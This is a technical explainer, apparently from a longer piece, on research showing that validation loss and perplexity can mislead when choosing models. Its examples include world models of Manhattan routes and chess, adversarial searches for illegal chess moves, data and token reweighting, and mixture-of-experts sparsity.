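Vafa and colleagues trained models on directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each example gave a start and a destination, followed by turns such as "north" or "east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with distances altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. The researchers tested each model with detours, replacing some of its turns with random legal ones and letting it continue from there.

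| | Shortest routes | Altered distances | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe finds current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score (recall) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
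| Valid routes, 50% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The shortest-route model found the best possible route 97% of the time, but a single detour usually caused it to produce an invalid route. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so replacing 1% of turns would affect roughly a third of journeys. The share of valid routes fell by almost that much when 1% of turns were replaced.

Vafa and colleagues report no losses for these models, but the model trained on random walks, which had the best map, almost certainly had the highest loss. An average intersection has about two exits, so the next turn of a random walk is almost as hard to predict as a coin toss. A shortest route is easier to predict because its start and end nearly determine it. Losses on such different routes aren't comparable, and a developer who chose the model with the lowest loss would reject the one with the best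 map.

The random-walk model also had far more training data, 4.7 billion tokens against 120 million for the shortest-route model. The extra data is unlikely to be the main reason for its success, because the model trained on altered distances had 1.7 billion tokens and the same 1.5 billion parameters but handled detours no better than the shortest-route model.

The compression and distinction scores are a little unfair to models trained on shortest routes. Such a model should give a legal but wasteful turn almost no probability, and the 1% threshold then counts that turn as one the model rules out. The detour test avoids this problem because it checks only whether the turns the model picks exist.

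Othello models showed the same pattern. A model trained on championship games had a compression score of 0.00, compared with 0.98 for one trained on synthetic games. Both played legally when their moves were not changed, but when 10% of moves were replaced at random, only 5% of the championship model's games remained legal, compared with 97% of the other model's. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains that random play includes bad moves that champions would never make. Li and Jiang gave a similar reason for keeping weak players' games in their training data.

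A different training objective may also help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) used the shortest-route data and found that models trained to predict several tokens at once had better compression scores than those trained to predict only the next one.

### Searching for an illegal move

The rate of legal moves is an average over ordinary games. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) search for games in which a chess model fails. They call a model sound if it makes a legal move after every legal sequence of moves, so a single counterexample proves that it is unsound.

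Their search program plays White against the model and always moves legally. For each legal move, it finds the illegal reply to which the model would give the highest probability. It then plays the move for which that probability is greatest:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)}\ \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$$

Here s is the game so far, W(s) is the set of legal moves, and M(b | sa) is the probability that the model assigns to reply b after White plays a. The attack succeeds if the model plays an illegal move or predicts the end of a game that isn't over. A variant of the attack adds up the probabilities of illegal replies instead of using only the largest.

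Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training objectives. Three collections contained random legal games and three contained games by people or chess engines. The models learned to predict either the move actually played or the distribution of all legal moves, in each case with or without extra training to report the position. None of the 24 was sound. The table gives results for eight of the models without the extra training, using the variant attack from 1,000 openings:

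| Training games | Objective | Perplexity | Legal moves | Probe accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million random | move played | 5.76 | 99.86% | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| 10 million random | all legal moves | 6.24 | 99.85% | 94.1% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality | move played | 3.13 | 96.40% | 90.1% | 100% |
| 500,000 high-quality | all legal moves | 6.66 | 96.71% | 88.5% | 100% |
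| 8 million by engines | move played | 2.38 | 99.77% | 96.4% | 64.4% |
| 8 million by engines | all legal moves | 5.10 | 99.91% | 95.8% | 98.5% |
| 16 million from Lichess | move played | 2.16 | 99.85% | 97.0% | 48.1% |
| 16 million from Lichess | all legal moves | 5.92 | 99.98% | 97.3% | 95.1% |

Perplexities are comparable only between models trained on the same collection of games, because each collection had its own test games. A model's rate of legal moves is a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Among the models trained on the moves played, the one trained on 10 million random games and the one trained on Lichess games made legal moves at almost the same rate, but the attack succeeded about twice as often against the random-game model.

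Even the Lichess model is weaker than it looks, because the attack started from openings in the model's training data. When Balogh and Jelasity used 20 random moves as the opening, counting each player's turn as one move, the success rate of their original attack rose from about 39% to 67%. With 60 random moves, it reached 86%. They suggest that the model's moves usually lead the game towards familiar positions. But their original openings were only 10 moves long, so some of the increase may come from starting the attack later in the game.

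Some of the failures are games that the model ended early, which isn't evidence that it tracks the board badly. About 70% of the Lichess games ended before the rules required it, mostly because a player resigned or both agreed to a draw, and a model that imitates this fails the test. When White played the moves to which the Lichess model gave the highest probability, nearly nine in ten of the failures that Balogh and Jelasity classified were early endings. Their main conclusion still looks solid, since most attacks on most models produced illegal moves, and another 24 models with a newer architecture were also unsound.

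Perplexity is a poor detector of illegal moves because they have little effect on it. If a model gives a share ε of its probability to illegal moves and is otherwise perfect, its loss per move exceeds that of a perfect model by only −ln(1−ε), or roughly ε for small ε. Eliminating a 1% chance of an illegal move therefore lowers the loss by about 0.01 nats. When Balogh and Jelasity increased the training data from 2 million to 10 million random games, the rate of illegal moves fell from 0.86% to 0.14%, but perplexity rose slightly, from 5.71 to 5.76. The two models were tested on different games, which may explain the rise, but it would be hard to tell from these perplexities that the first model made illegal moves about six times as often as the second.

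### Training on all legal moves

Training on all legal moves greatly increases perplexity because the training targets spread probability across the legal moves, while perplexity is measured on the move that was actually played. The increase has nothing to do with how well the model tracks the board. Balogh and Jelasity write each move as two tokens, the starting square and the destination, with a third if a pawn promotes. The target for the first token divides the probability equally among all pieces that can move, and the target for the second divides it equally among the chosen piece's legal destinations.

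Suppose ten pieces can move and the player's chosen piece has four destinations. A model that has learned this objective perfectly gives the two tokens probabilities of 1/10 and 1/4, for a perplexity of √40, or about 6.3, however good or bad the move is. A model trained on the moves played might give each token a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. Balogh and Jelasity found a similar difference on Lichess games, where perplexity was 2.16 with training on the moves played and 5.92 with training on all legal moves. They call the perplexities of models trained on all legal moves "naturally lower" in one sentence, but their results show higher perplexity on all six collections, and their explanation also implies that it should be higher.

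On random games the increase in perplexity is small because there is little to predict beyond which moves are legal. The training target gives a queen with many legal moves the same probability as a pawn with one, but a random player who picks equally among legal moves will choose the queen more often. This mismatch is probably why perplexity rises at all.

On Lichess games, the model with much higher perplexity made fewer illegal moves, 0.02% against 0.15%. Choosing by perplexity would mean rejecting the model that followed the rules better in ordinary games. But the attack succeeded against that model about twice as often, so the model with lower perplexity was also better at resisting the attack.

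Attack success is not a fair comparison here, because the two models play games of very different lengths. Against an opponent that moved at random, games played by the model trained on all legal moves lasted 132 moves on average after the opening, because its training did not favor good moves. The ordinary Lichess model's games lasted 50, presumably because it won many of them quickly. Longer games give a model more chances to fail. Many also passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data, after which the models became extremely unreliable.

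A game also ends when the model delivers checkmate, so the longer games may not be the sign of resilience that Balogh and Jelasity take them to be. Against the random opponent, they classified failures in 17% of games for the model trained on all legal moves and 7% for the ordinary one. Counting all failures, the figures were 91% and 11%, and the classification probably leaves out failures after move 150. Dividing the classified failures by average game length gives the two models almost the same failure rate per move.

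### A board that the model may not use

Linear probes, which seem to test tracking more directly, can recover the board from models that are still vulnerable to the variant attack. Balogh and Jelasity trained some models to predict moves and report the position at the same time. When the training data was 10 million random games, a probe recovered the board with accuracy that rounded to 100%, yet the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. On Lichess games, the extra training also brought probe accuracy to 100%, but reduced attack success only from 48% to 42%. Perplexity and the rate of legal moves barely changed.

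The information about the board seems to have had little influence on the choice of move. Balogh and Jelasity tested this with another attack, which chose White's moves to make the probe as inaccurate as possible. The ordinary Lichess model made an illegal move in only about 6% of these games, compared with 11% when White moved at random. In about 80% of those cases, the move was also illegal on the board as the probe decoded it. However, the probe reads only the model's last layer, and the model could have used the board information in earlier layers.

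Probe accuracy can also be misleadingly high because empty squares are easy to predict. For the ordinary Lichess model, it was 97.0% over the whole board but 91.8% when Balogh and Jelasity counted only squares that held a piece or that the probe predicted did. The 98.0% that Li and Jiang reported for their large linear model may be inflated in the same way. Even a high score for their over-weighted model would not have proved that it was using the board to choose moves.

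### Human games and random games

Walker and Lyons trained models on 10 million human games to report the complete position after every move instead of predicting the next move. The position includes the contents of all 64 squares, whose turn it is, castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. Their validation loss therefore measures state tracking directly, whereas next-move loss also depends on how well the model predicts what a player will do.

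They compared a Transformer, the usual design for language models, with three recurrent designs called SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. A Transformer can look back at every earlier move each time it makes a prediction. A recurrent model keeps a running summary and updates it after each move. With about 8 million parameters, the Transformer reported 74% of positions in new human games without any error, and the recurrent models 97% to 99%. Larger models were nearly perfect on human games, so Walker and Lyons also tested them on games of random legal moves:

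| Model | Validation loss (millionths of a nat) | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *About 18 million parameters* | | | | |
| Transformer | 56.0 | 99.86% | 92.5% | 59.5% |
| SLiCE | 69.8 | 99.85% | 94.4% | 70.9% |
| Mamba-3 | 11.8 | 99.94% | 97.5% | 68.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 9.6 | 99.93% | 98.1% | 56.9% |
| *About 40 million parameters* | | | | |
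| Transformer | 7.5 | 99.96% | 97.4% | 72.9% |
| SLiCE | 13.2 | 99.95% | 96.6% | 73.5% |
| Mamba-3 | 0.7 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 81.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.8 | 99.96% | 98.7% | 61.2% |

The four largest models reported at least 99.95% of positions correctly in human games, but their accuracy ranged from 61% to 81% in full-length random games. They got every position right in 4% to 11% of those random games. Memorisation doesn't explain the high accuracy on human games, which stayed above 99.9% when Walker and Lyons excluded positions that had appeared in training.

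Length accounts for most of the drop. The random games averaged 328 moves and the human games 69, again counting each player's turn. When Walker and Lyons cut the random games to human lengths, the largest models scored 97% to 99%. At these lengths, validation loss on human games predicted accuracy on random games well. Ranking the four designs by this loss gave the right order at three of the four sizes tested, and at 18 million parameters it swapped only the bottom two.

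On full-length random games, validation loss was a very poor guide to accuracy among the larger models. At 18 million parameters, Gated DeltaNet had the lowest loss and the lowest accuracy, while SLiCE had the highest loss and the highest accuracy. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so a second training run might change the order, but an accuracy gap of 14 percentage points is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

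Gated DeltaNet's main weakness was counting moves. At 40 million parameters, it placed every piece correctly in 87% of positions in full-length random games, compared with 81% for the Transformer. But it got the move counters right in only 66%, compared with the Transformer's 85%, probably because few human games last long enough to give practice with large numbers. A developer who needed only the positions of the pieces would still have been right to choose Gated DeltaNet, which had the lower validation loss.

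## Language models trained on reweighted data and tokens

Developers of language models also reweight their training data by source, document or token. Some of the resulting models had a higher validation loss than a model trained without reweighting but did better on the tasks they were tested on. This can happen because ordinary validation loss counts every token equally, which favours a model trained the same way. Reweighting helped when the tokens that mattered were a small part of the data, but it harmed other abilities when it reduced the training they needed.

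### Choosing a mixture by its validation loss

Fine-tuning data usually come from several sources, such as maths problems, code and general instructions, and a developer has to decide how much of each to use. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, choose the mixture that they predict will have the lowest validation loss. They estimate the loss on source i as

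$$L_i \approx C_i\left(N_i + k_i N_{\text{other}}^{\alpha_i}\right)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

where Nᵢ is the number of training tokens from that source, N_other is the number from all the others, and Eᵢ is a floor. The term with k and α converts the other sources' tokens into an equivalent number from source i, since practice at following general instructions also helps a model with maths problems.

The constants come from training runs on small samples, in which one source at a time is cut to a half or a third of its usual size, or doubled or tripled. An optimiser then finds the share of each source that gives the lowest total loss for a larger budget. Each extra token from a source reduces the loss by less than the one before, so the best mixture includes some of every source.

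Within each set of small runs, the amount of data from other sources never changed, so fitting the formula to them can't determine k and α separately, although the formula needs both to predict losses at larger budgets. Even so, across four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and budgets of 5 to 200 million tokens, the chosen mixture's perplexity averaged only 0.66% above that of the best of 21 mixtures found by trial.

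Low perplexity did not reliably bring high scores, however. Li and colleagues reweighted Orca, a public collection of fine-tuning data with four sources, and compared their mixture with three simpler ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta:

| Mixture | Perplexity | AGIEval (exam questions) | HellaSwag (common sense) | Safety | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for loss | 1.643 | 52.6 | 67.6 | 44.3 | 54.8 |
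| Equal numbers of examples | 1.644 | 53.7 | 67.8 | 41.9 | 54.5 |
| Equal numbers of tokens | 1.666 | 52.6 | 67.6 | 49.4 | 56.5 |
| Original proportions | 1.668 | 53.3 | 67.2 | 51.1 | 57.2 |

The mixture with the highest perplexity had the best mean score, and the two with the lowest perplexity had the worst. But almost all of the difference comes from the safety score, which averages a test of recognising toxic text and a test of avoiding common falsehoods. Without the safety score, the four means lie between 60.1 and 60.8. The perplexities are also very close, since 1.643 and 1.668 differ by only 0.015 nats in loss. The reversal did not recur with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, where two mixtures tied for the lowest perplexity, and one had the best mean score while the other tied for the worst. Perplexity on Orca's sources seems to have had little relation to safety scores.

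Li and colleagues blame the mismatch between Orca's held-out text and the tests, and recommend using data sources that correspond to skills. Tulu 3, another public collection, has six such sources, and validation loss predicted test scores better there. The optimised mixture had the lowest average perplexity for all three models they tested. It also had the best mean score for two of them and the second-best for the third.

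Matching the sources to skills did not always help. One of Tulu 3's sources trains models to follow precise instructions, such as keeping to a word limit. With the optimised mixture, the Llama 70B model's perplexity on held-out examples from this source fell from 2.167 to 2.056, and the two values are comparable. But its success rate on IFEval, a test of the same skill, fell from 65.3% to 51.2%. IFEval has 541 prompts, so this fall is much too large to be sampling noise.

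Li and colleagues suspect repetition. They had raised this source from 2% of the data to almost 16%, and because it contains few examples, the model saw each one many times. The model may have learned the style of this source's answers, which would lower its loss on other answers in that style without helping it follow new instructions. Simple memorisation would normally have raised the held-out loss instead. The model scored even lower on IFEval, at 45.8% and 46.7%, with the two equal-share mixtures, which also repeated these examples. But Qwen2.5 32B improved on IFEval with all three new mixtures, from 57.7% to between 61.2% and 64.3%, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

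In a smaller experiment, lower loss came with higher accuracy. Training on a mixture of 68% general instructions and 32% medical questions gave a perplexity of 5.42 on medical questions and an accuracy of 76.8%, compared with 5.48 and 76.4% for training on medical questions alone. This is weak evidence, because a difference of 0.4 percentage points would be two questions in a test of 500.

### Better scores with higher perplexity

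In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) trained models to handle longer inputs and varied the share of long documents, such as books and code repositories, in the training data. Perplexity kept improving as they raised that share to 100%. But training on long documents alone hurt performance on tasks with long inputs, and a mixture that included good short documents did better. The short documents may have preserved abilities that the tasks needed, since predicting the next word of a novel gives little practice at answering questions about it.

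Gao and colleagues therefore chose between training methods by how well the resulting models scored on a broad set of tasks after fine-tuning. Their final 8-billion-parameter model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on most of the long-input tasks, with only 5% as many tokens of long-context training.

Pruning training data gives some documents a weight of zero. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) trained a small model with 125 million parameters, used it to calculate the perplexity of every document in a collection, and kept half of the documents. Keeping the half with the highest perplexity worked best for the Pile, a varied collection with many scientific papers and a lot of code, while keeping the middle half by perplexity worked better for Dolma, which is mostly web pages.

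They then trained larger models on the full and pruned collections and tested them on 33 tasks. They rescaled each score so that 0 means chance and 100 means perfect:

| Model and training data | Test perplexity | Mean score | Symbolic problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, full Pile | 7.83 | 13.73 | 3.53 |
| 1B, pruned Pile | 8.51 | 15.62 | 3.36 |
| 1B, full Dolma | 13.53 | 13.84 | 3.58 |
| 1B, pruned Dolma | 14.33 | 15.35 | 3.44 |
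| 3B, full Pile | not reported | 18.63 | 4.88 |
| 3B, pruned Pile | not reported | 20.67 | 2.91 |
| 3B, full Dolma | not reported | 19.20 | 4.40 |
| 3B, pruned Dolma | not reported | 19.79 | 3.30 |

The models with lower perplexity had lower mean scores. The comparison is fair here because both models in each pair had the same tokenizer and test text. Their losses differed by 0.083 nats for the Pile and 0.057 for Dolma. Ankner and colleagues ran each experiment twice. They chose the pruning rules after trying several, which may make the smaller models' results look better than they are, but the same rules also raised the larger models' mean scores.

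The higher perplexity still reflected a real weakness. The test text came from the unpruned collection, and pruning the Pile changed the mix of training text. It nearly doubled the shares of two collections of web pages and cut those of biomedical papers, arXiv papers and GitHub code by at least two-thirds. Scores on symbolic problem solving fell in all four comparisons. Two of the falls were tiny, but the larger model's margin over chance was 40% smaller when it was trained on the pruned Pile. A developer who wanted a model for mathematics or code might have been right to prefer the one with lower perplexity. Separate losses for web text, papers and code would have shown the trade-off.

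### One verdict in 200 tokens

Suppose a model checks a claim by writing a 200-token answer that starts with a one-token verdict of "true" or "false" and then explains it. If the verdict is no better than a coin flip, its loss of 0.69 nats adds only 0.0035 to the mean loss per token. A second model with perfect verdicts would still have a higher mean loss if its loss on each token of the explanation were 0.004 nats higher.

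*Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model with almost exactly this problem. The model checks answers about company accounts. During training, it learned to give a verdict followed by an analysis of about 150 tokens. In use, a program reads the verdict from the first token and normally stops there, so the quality of the analysis matters little.

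To test the model, Agand took correct answers and made false copies, for example by replacing one year's figure with the next year's. The model gets a pair right only if it accepts the original and rejects the copy. With ordinary training, it quickly reached a low validation loss (Agand doesn't give the value), but its accuracy on the pairs was close to random. At an early checkpoint, it accepted 89.4% of the correct answers but rejected only 19.2% of the false ones. It got 11.5% of the pairs right, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it accepted most answers, true or false.

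Agand attributes the failure to the verdict's small share of the loss, which was one token in 151, and gave the verdict a weight of 50. That raised its share of the total weight from 0.7% to 25%. The heavier weight made training unstable, so Agand also capped the loss on any one token. A further problem was that the model had a third verdict available, for claims that are general knowledge, and began to overuse it to avoid the large penalties for confusing true and false. Reducing that verdict's weight to 10 corrected this:

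| Training loss | Pairs right | Correct answers accepted | False answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.5% | 89.4% | 19.2% |
| Verdict weighted 50 times | 29.5% | 65.7% | 58.1% |
| With a cap on the loss | 22.9% | 73.9% | 29.9% |
| With a cap, and less weight on the third verdict | 32.5% | 63.7% | 45.2% |
| The same, with a revised prompt | 36.3% | 77.7% | 43.3% |

The cap takes effect when the model gives the correct verdict a probability below e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. Below that probability, the loss no longer changes with the model's parameters, so the model learns nothing from its most confident mistakes. This may be why the model caught fewer false answers with the cap.

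After full training, the weighted model got 93.0% of pairs right, though it still rejected 18.5% of valid answers. Agand reports no fully trained model with the ordinary loss, so we can't tell how much the weighting contributed. The early checkpoints suggest that weighting helped considerably, but most of the improvement came later, and longer training might have helped the ordinary model too. The problem was much easier to detect than to repair, since validation loss on the verdict alone would have revealed it.

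### A first step that the model can't copy

The decisive token was easy to overlook in the fact-checking example, but such tokens can also be hard to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) gave models a star-shaped map, with several arms of equal length leading out from a central point. The model was given the centre, a goal at the end of one arm and a shuffled list of the connections, and had to write the path from the centre to the goal.

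During training, the model predicts each step from the correct steps before it. Once the path has entered an arm, the model just has to look up the path's latest point in the list and copy the point it connects to. Only the first step requires identifying which arm leads to the goal. To do that, the model would have to trace an arm from one end to the other before writing anything.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models learned the copying and guessed the first step. With d arms and a path of T tokens, a model that copies perfectly and guesses the arm has a mean loss of

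$$L = \frac{\ln d}{T}$$

For five arms and a path of 20 tokens, the loss is 0.08 nats, although the model reaches the goal only 20% of the time. Longer paths make the loss smaller without improving the success rate. A model that solved the task would have a loss of zero, so validation loss would still rank the two models correctly. But a developer who sees a loss close to zero may wrongly conclude that the task is almost solved.

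Extra weight on the first step probably wouldn't be enough for the path-finding model. The fact-checker could find its verdict by comparing an answer with a document, and needed a stronger training signal to do so. The path-finding model needs a chain of intermediate steps, and the copying shortcut removes the training signal that would have taught it to trace them. Bachmann and Nagarajan had more success when they reversed the order of the answer. A model that writes the path backwards from the goal doesn't have to guess, because each point has only one connection leading back towards the centre.

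### Tokens that need distant context

In long documents, the tokens that test whether a model uses earlier passages are also a small part of the total. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) gives an example from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, where the character Melquíades reappears after an absence of 10,000 tokens. A model given only the last 8,000 tokens had a loss of 4.84 nats on the first token of his name. With 32,000 tokens of context, the loss fell to 3.76. The loss on most of the surrounding words changed little.

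Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a measure called LongPPL from such differences, in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* A reference model predicts every token twice, once with the full text before it and once with only a short stretch. The tokens that count, which they call key tokens, are those that meet two conditions:

$$K = \{\,t : \ell_{\text{short}}(t)-\ell_{\text{full}}(t) > a \ \text{ and } \ \ell_{\text{full}}(t) < b\,\}$$

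Here ℓ is the reference model's loss on token t, and a and b are fixed thresholds. The first condition keeps tokens that distant text makes much easier to predict. The second drops those that remain hard even with the full text. LongPPL is then the perplexity of the model under test on the key tokens alone:

$$\text{LongPPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{t\in K}\ell_{\text{model}}(t)\right)$$

Fang and colleagues report correlations as strong as −0.96 between LongPPL and scores on long-context benchmarks, where ordinary perplexity was a much poorer guide.

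*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that LongPPL was often unstable, with occasional enormous values, on documents with fewer than ten key tokens, and excludes those documents. LongPPL also adds little when the text is short. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which compares ways of writing out the reasoning behind an answer, two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

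Distant text helps models predict many tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) measured how each token's loss changed when the available context doubled. In almost all settings the loss fell on more than 40% of tokens, and it always fell on more tokens than it rose on. LongPPL's focus on a few tokens is compatible with this result, because the loss may fall slightly on many tokens and a great deal on a few. But a developer who uses LongPPL ignores the small gains, which makes more sense for finding a fact in a long report than for continuing a novel in the same style.

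### Training on the tokens that need context

Helm and colleagues used a similar comparison to weight the training loss. Their score for each token is the absolute difference between its log probabilities with short and long context:

$$s_t = \left|\ln p_{\text{short}}(x_t) - \ln p_{\text{long}}(x_t)\right|$$

They trained Llama 3 8B, which could originally handle 8,000 tokens, to handle 32,000. In some versions they trained only on the highest-scoring tokens. In others they used graded weights, a blend of one quarter score and three quarters equal weighting. The short-context prediction came either from the original model or from the model in training, with its view of the text cut short. Perplexity in the table is for held-out books at 32,000 tokens:

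| Training weights | Perplexity | LongBench (long documents) | RULER (long artificial tasks) | MMLU (short exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.47 | 38.2 | 77.9 | 62.3 |
| Equal | 8.55 | 44.4 | 89.9 | 63.4 |
| Graded, original model | 8.70 | 43.9 | 90.3 | 63.1 |
| Graded, model in training | 8.87 | 45.1 | 90.1 | 62.9 |
| Top 40%, original model | 8.96 | 45.1 | 90.4 | 63.7 |
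| Top 20%, model in training | 9.69 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 60.2 |

The model without further training has the worst perplexity and is also the worst on long documents. Among the five trained versions, however, perplexity is misleading. Equal weights gave the lowest perplexity, while training on the top 20% of tokens gave the best LongBench score but the highest perplexity, by 0.125 nats. The perplexities are comparable because they were all computed on the same books with equal weights.

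Nearly all of the improvement in the LongBench average came from the benchmark's artificial tasks, where the score rose from 28.3 to 44.8. In the other five categories, including questions about real documents, scores changed by no more than 1.2 points. When Helm and colleagues extended Phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft, the same two weightings that used the model being trained raised its RULER score slightly but lowered its LongBench score. Weighting seems to have taught the models to retrieve information from a long text without making them much better at using it.

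Training on the top 20% also lowered the MMLU score by 3.2 points and the score on a set of short reasoning problems from 58.3 to 53.0. The cause is a flaw in the scoring. The short and long contexts are identical for the first 8,000 tokens of a document, so every score there is zero and the model never trains on those tokens. Its perplexity at 8,000 tokens was 10.56, almost the same as the 10.55 it would have had with no further training.

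When the original model supplied the short-context predictions, early tokens could also receive a score, because the two models differed in their training as well as in the context available to them. The model trained this way kept its MMLU score and still did slightly better than equal weighting on long documents. The harm therefore came mainly from leaving out a whole class of tokens, rather than from emphasising the others. The damaged model's higher perplexity partly reflected real harm, as it did for the models trained on pruned data.

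### Strengthening a known circuit

If developers know which part of a model performs a skill, they can check directly whether reweighting strengthens that part. Wang and Murfet (2026) did this in *Patterning* for the induction circuit, a group of attention heads (components that look back at earlier tokens) that continues repeated phrases. If "phospholipase A2" has appeared in a text and the first half of the name appears again, the circuit finds the earlier occurrence and copies what came next.

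One study used a small language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. For each training token, the researchers estimated how each head would respond to slightly more training on that token. One pattern in these responses picked out the tokens that complete repeated phrases. The researchers then trained new models with weights of 0, 1, 2 or 4 on those tokens, and repeated each experiment four times.

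A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Weights of 2 and 4 made it form earlier and grow stronger. Models with ordinary weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. The estimates took about 500 times as much computation as training the original model.

On ordinary test text with equal weights, the model with a weight of 1 had the lowest loss and the model with a weight of 0 had the highest. The missing circuit therefore showed up as higher loss, but the models with stronger circuits also had higher loss than the ordinary one. The ordinary model isn't necessarily worse, because Wang and Murfet measured the circuit by where its attention heads attended and did not test whether a stronger circuit improved performance on any task. Strengthening the circuit may have worsened other predictions that matter more.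 The paper also compared the losses of only one model per weight, so small differences may be noise.

Reweighting can also change which rule a model learns when several fit the data equally well. Wang and Murfet trained models to recognise correctly nested brackets, such as "(())". The training data contained no sequences like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Both rules also give the right answers on held-out examples of the same kind, so telling them apart requires testing the model on the missing sequences, which a model that counts will accept.

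To predict which rule a model would learn, Wang and Murfet used a result from Bayesian statistics. The learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

$$F \approx nL + \lambda\ln n$$

where n is the number of training examples, L is the loss and λ measures how precisely the parameters have to be set. When two rules have the same loss, the one with the smaller λ wins. The result describes an idealised learner, and whether ordinary training behaves in the same way is still a hypothesis.

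With the original data, 100 models averaged 31% accuracy on the missing sequences, since most had learned to count. Wang and Murfet then replaced about 18% of the training data with sequences that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject these sequences, so a model could still fit all the training data with either rule. But the new examples increased λ for the nesting rule, and all 100 new models learned to count, averaging 0.4% accuracy on the missing sequences. Another set of examples, with two more brackets of one kind than of the other, raised the average to 50%. These examples made the nesting rule simpler, although Wang and Murfet had expected them to make counting more complex.

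## Model designs that lower loss and weaken reasoning

Developers can also lower a model's loss by changing its design, but some of these changes make the model worse at problems that take several steps. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, can gain parameters without doing more computation per token. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) reports that as these models gained parameters, their validation loss fell and they recalled more facts, but beyond a certain size they solved fewer school mathematics problems. Conversely, looped models, which run the same layers several times, have higher loss than ordinary models that do as much computation, yet some of them are better at mathematics.

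### How a mixture of experts works

A Transformer layer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has E feed-forward networks, or experts, instead of one. A small router gives each expert a score s for the current token x, and the layer runs only the set K of the k experts with the highest scores:

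$$y = \sum_{i\in K} g_i\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in K} e^{s_j}}$$

If k is 2 and the two highest scores are 2 and 1, the first expert's output gets a weight of 0.73 and the second's gets 0.27. The other experts are not run for that token, so adding experts makes the model larger but barely changes the computation per token. An extra term in the training loss stops the router from sending most tokens to a few experts.

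One of the smallest models that Nakamura and colleagues released has 8 experts per layer and 320 million parameters, of which 170 million are active for any one token. The version with 128 experts per layer has 3.3 billion parameters, but the number active is still 170 million. Sparsity, 1 − k/E, is the share of a layer's E experts that stay idle when k are active. It is 75% for the first model and 98.4% for the second.

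Most leading open models of 2025 were very sparse. In a talk, Yokota (2025), who worked on the same experiments, lists Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token, and DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. Yokota also points to earlier scaling experiments in which the sparsest model had the lowest loss at every size, so anyone choosing by loss alone would keep adding experts.

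### More experts, lower loss and fewer correct answers

Nakamura and colleagues trained models with 16 layers, 8 to 256 experts per layer and k from 2 to 16. The width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model) was 512, 1,024 or 2,048. They trained every model on the same 125 billion tokens: 43 billion of web text, 32 billion of mathematics, 49 billion of scientific and reference text and 1 billion of code. They held back 1% of this text for validation, so the losses are comparable.

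With width and k fixed, adding experts lowered both training and validation loss. Scores also improved on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. But accuracy on two tests of school mathematics rose at first, then levelled off or fell while the loss continued to improve. The tests were GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, and GSM-Plus, which has eight altered versions of each.

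Nakamura and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct worked solutions. On both mathematics tests, this loss fell and then rose as experts were added, so the decline was not caused by the way the tests mark answers. The largest models were worse at predicting correct solutions even though they were better at predicting text in general. The size of the decline is harder to determine because the researchers plotted the results without giving a table of scores.

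Memorisation was another possible cause, because the training text included GSM8K's training problems and billions of tokens of synthetic problems modelled on them. Nakamura and colleagues removed about 6 billion tokens of this material and replaced it with other mathematical text. Scores fell, but the models with the most experts still did worse than those with fewer.

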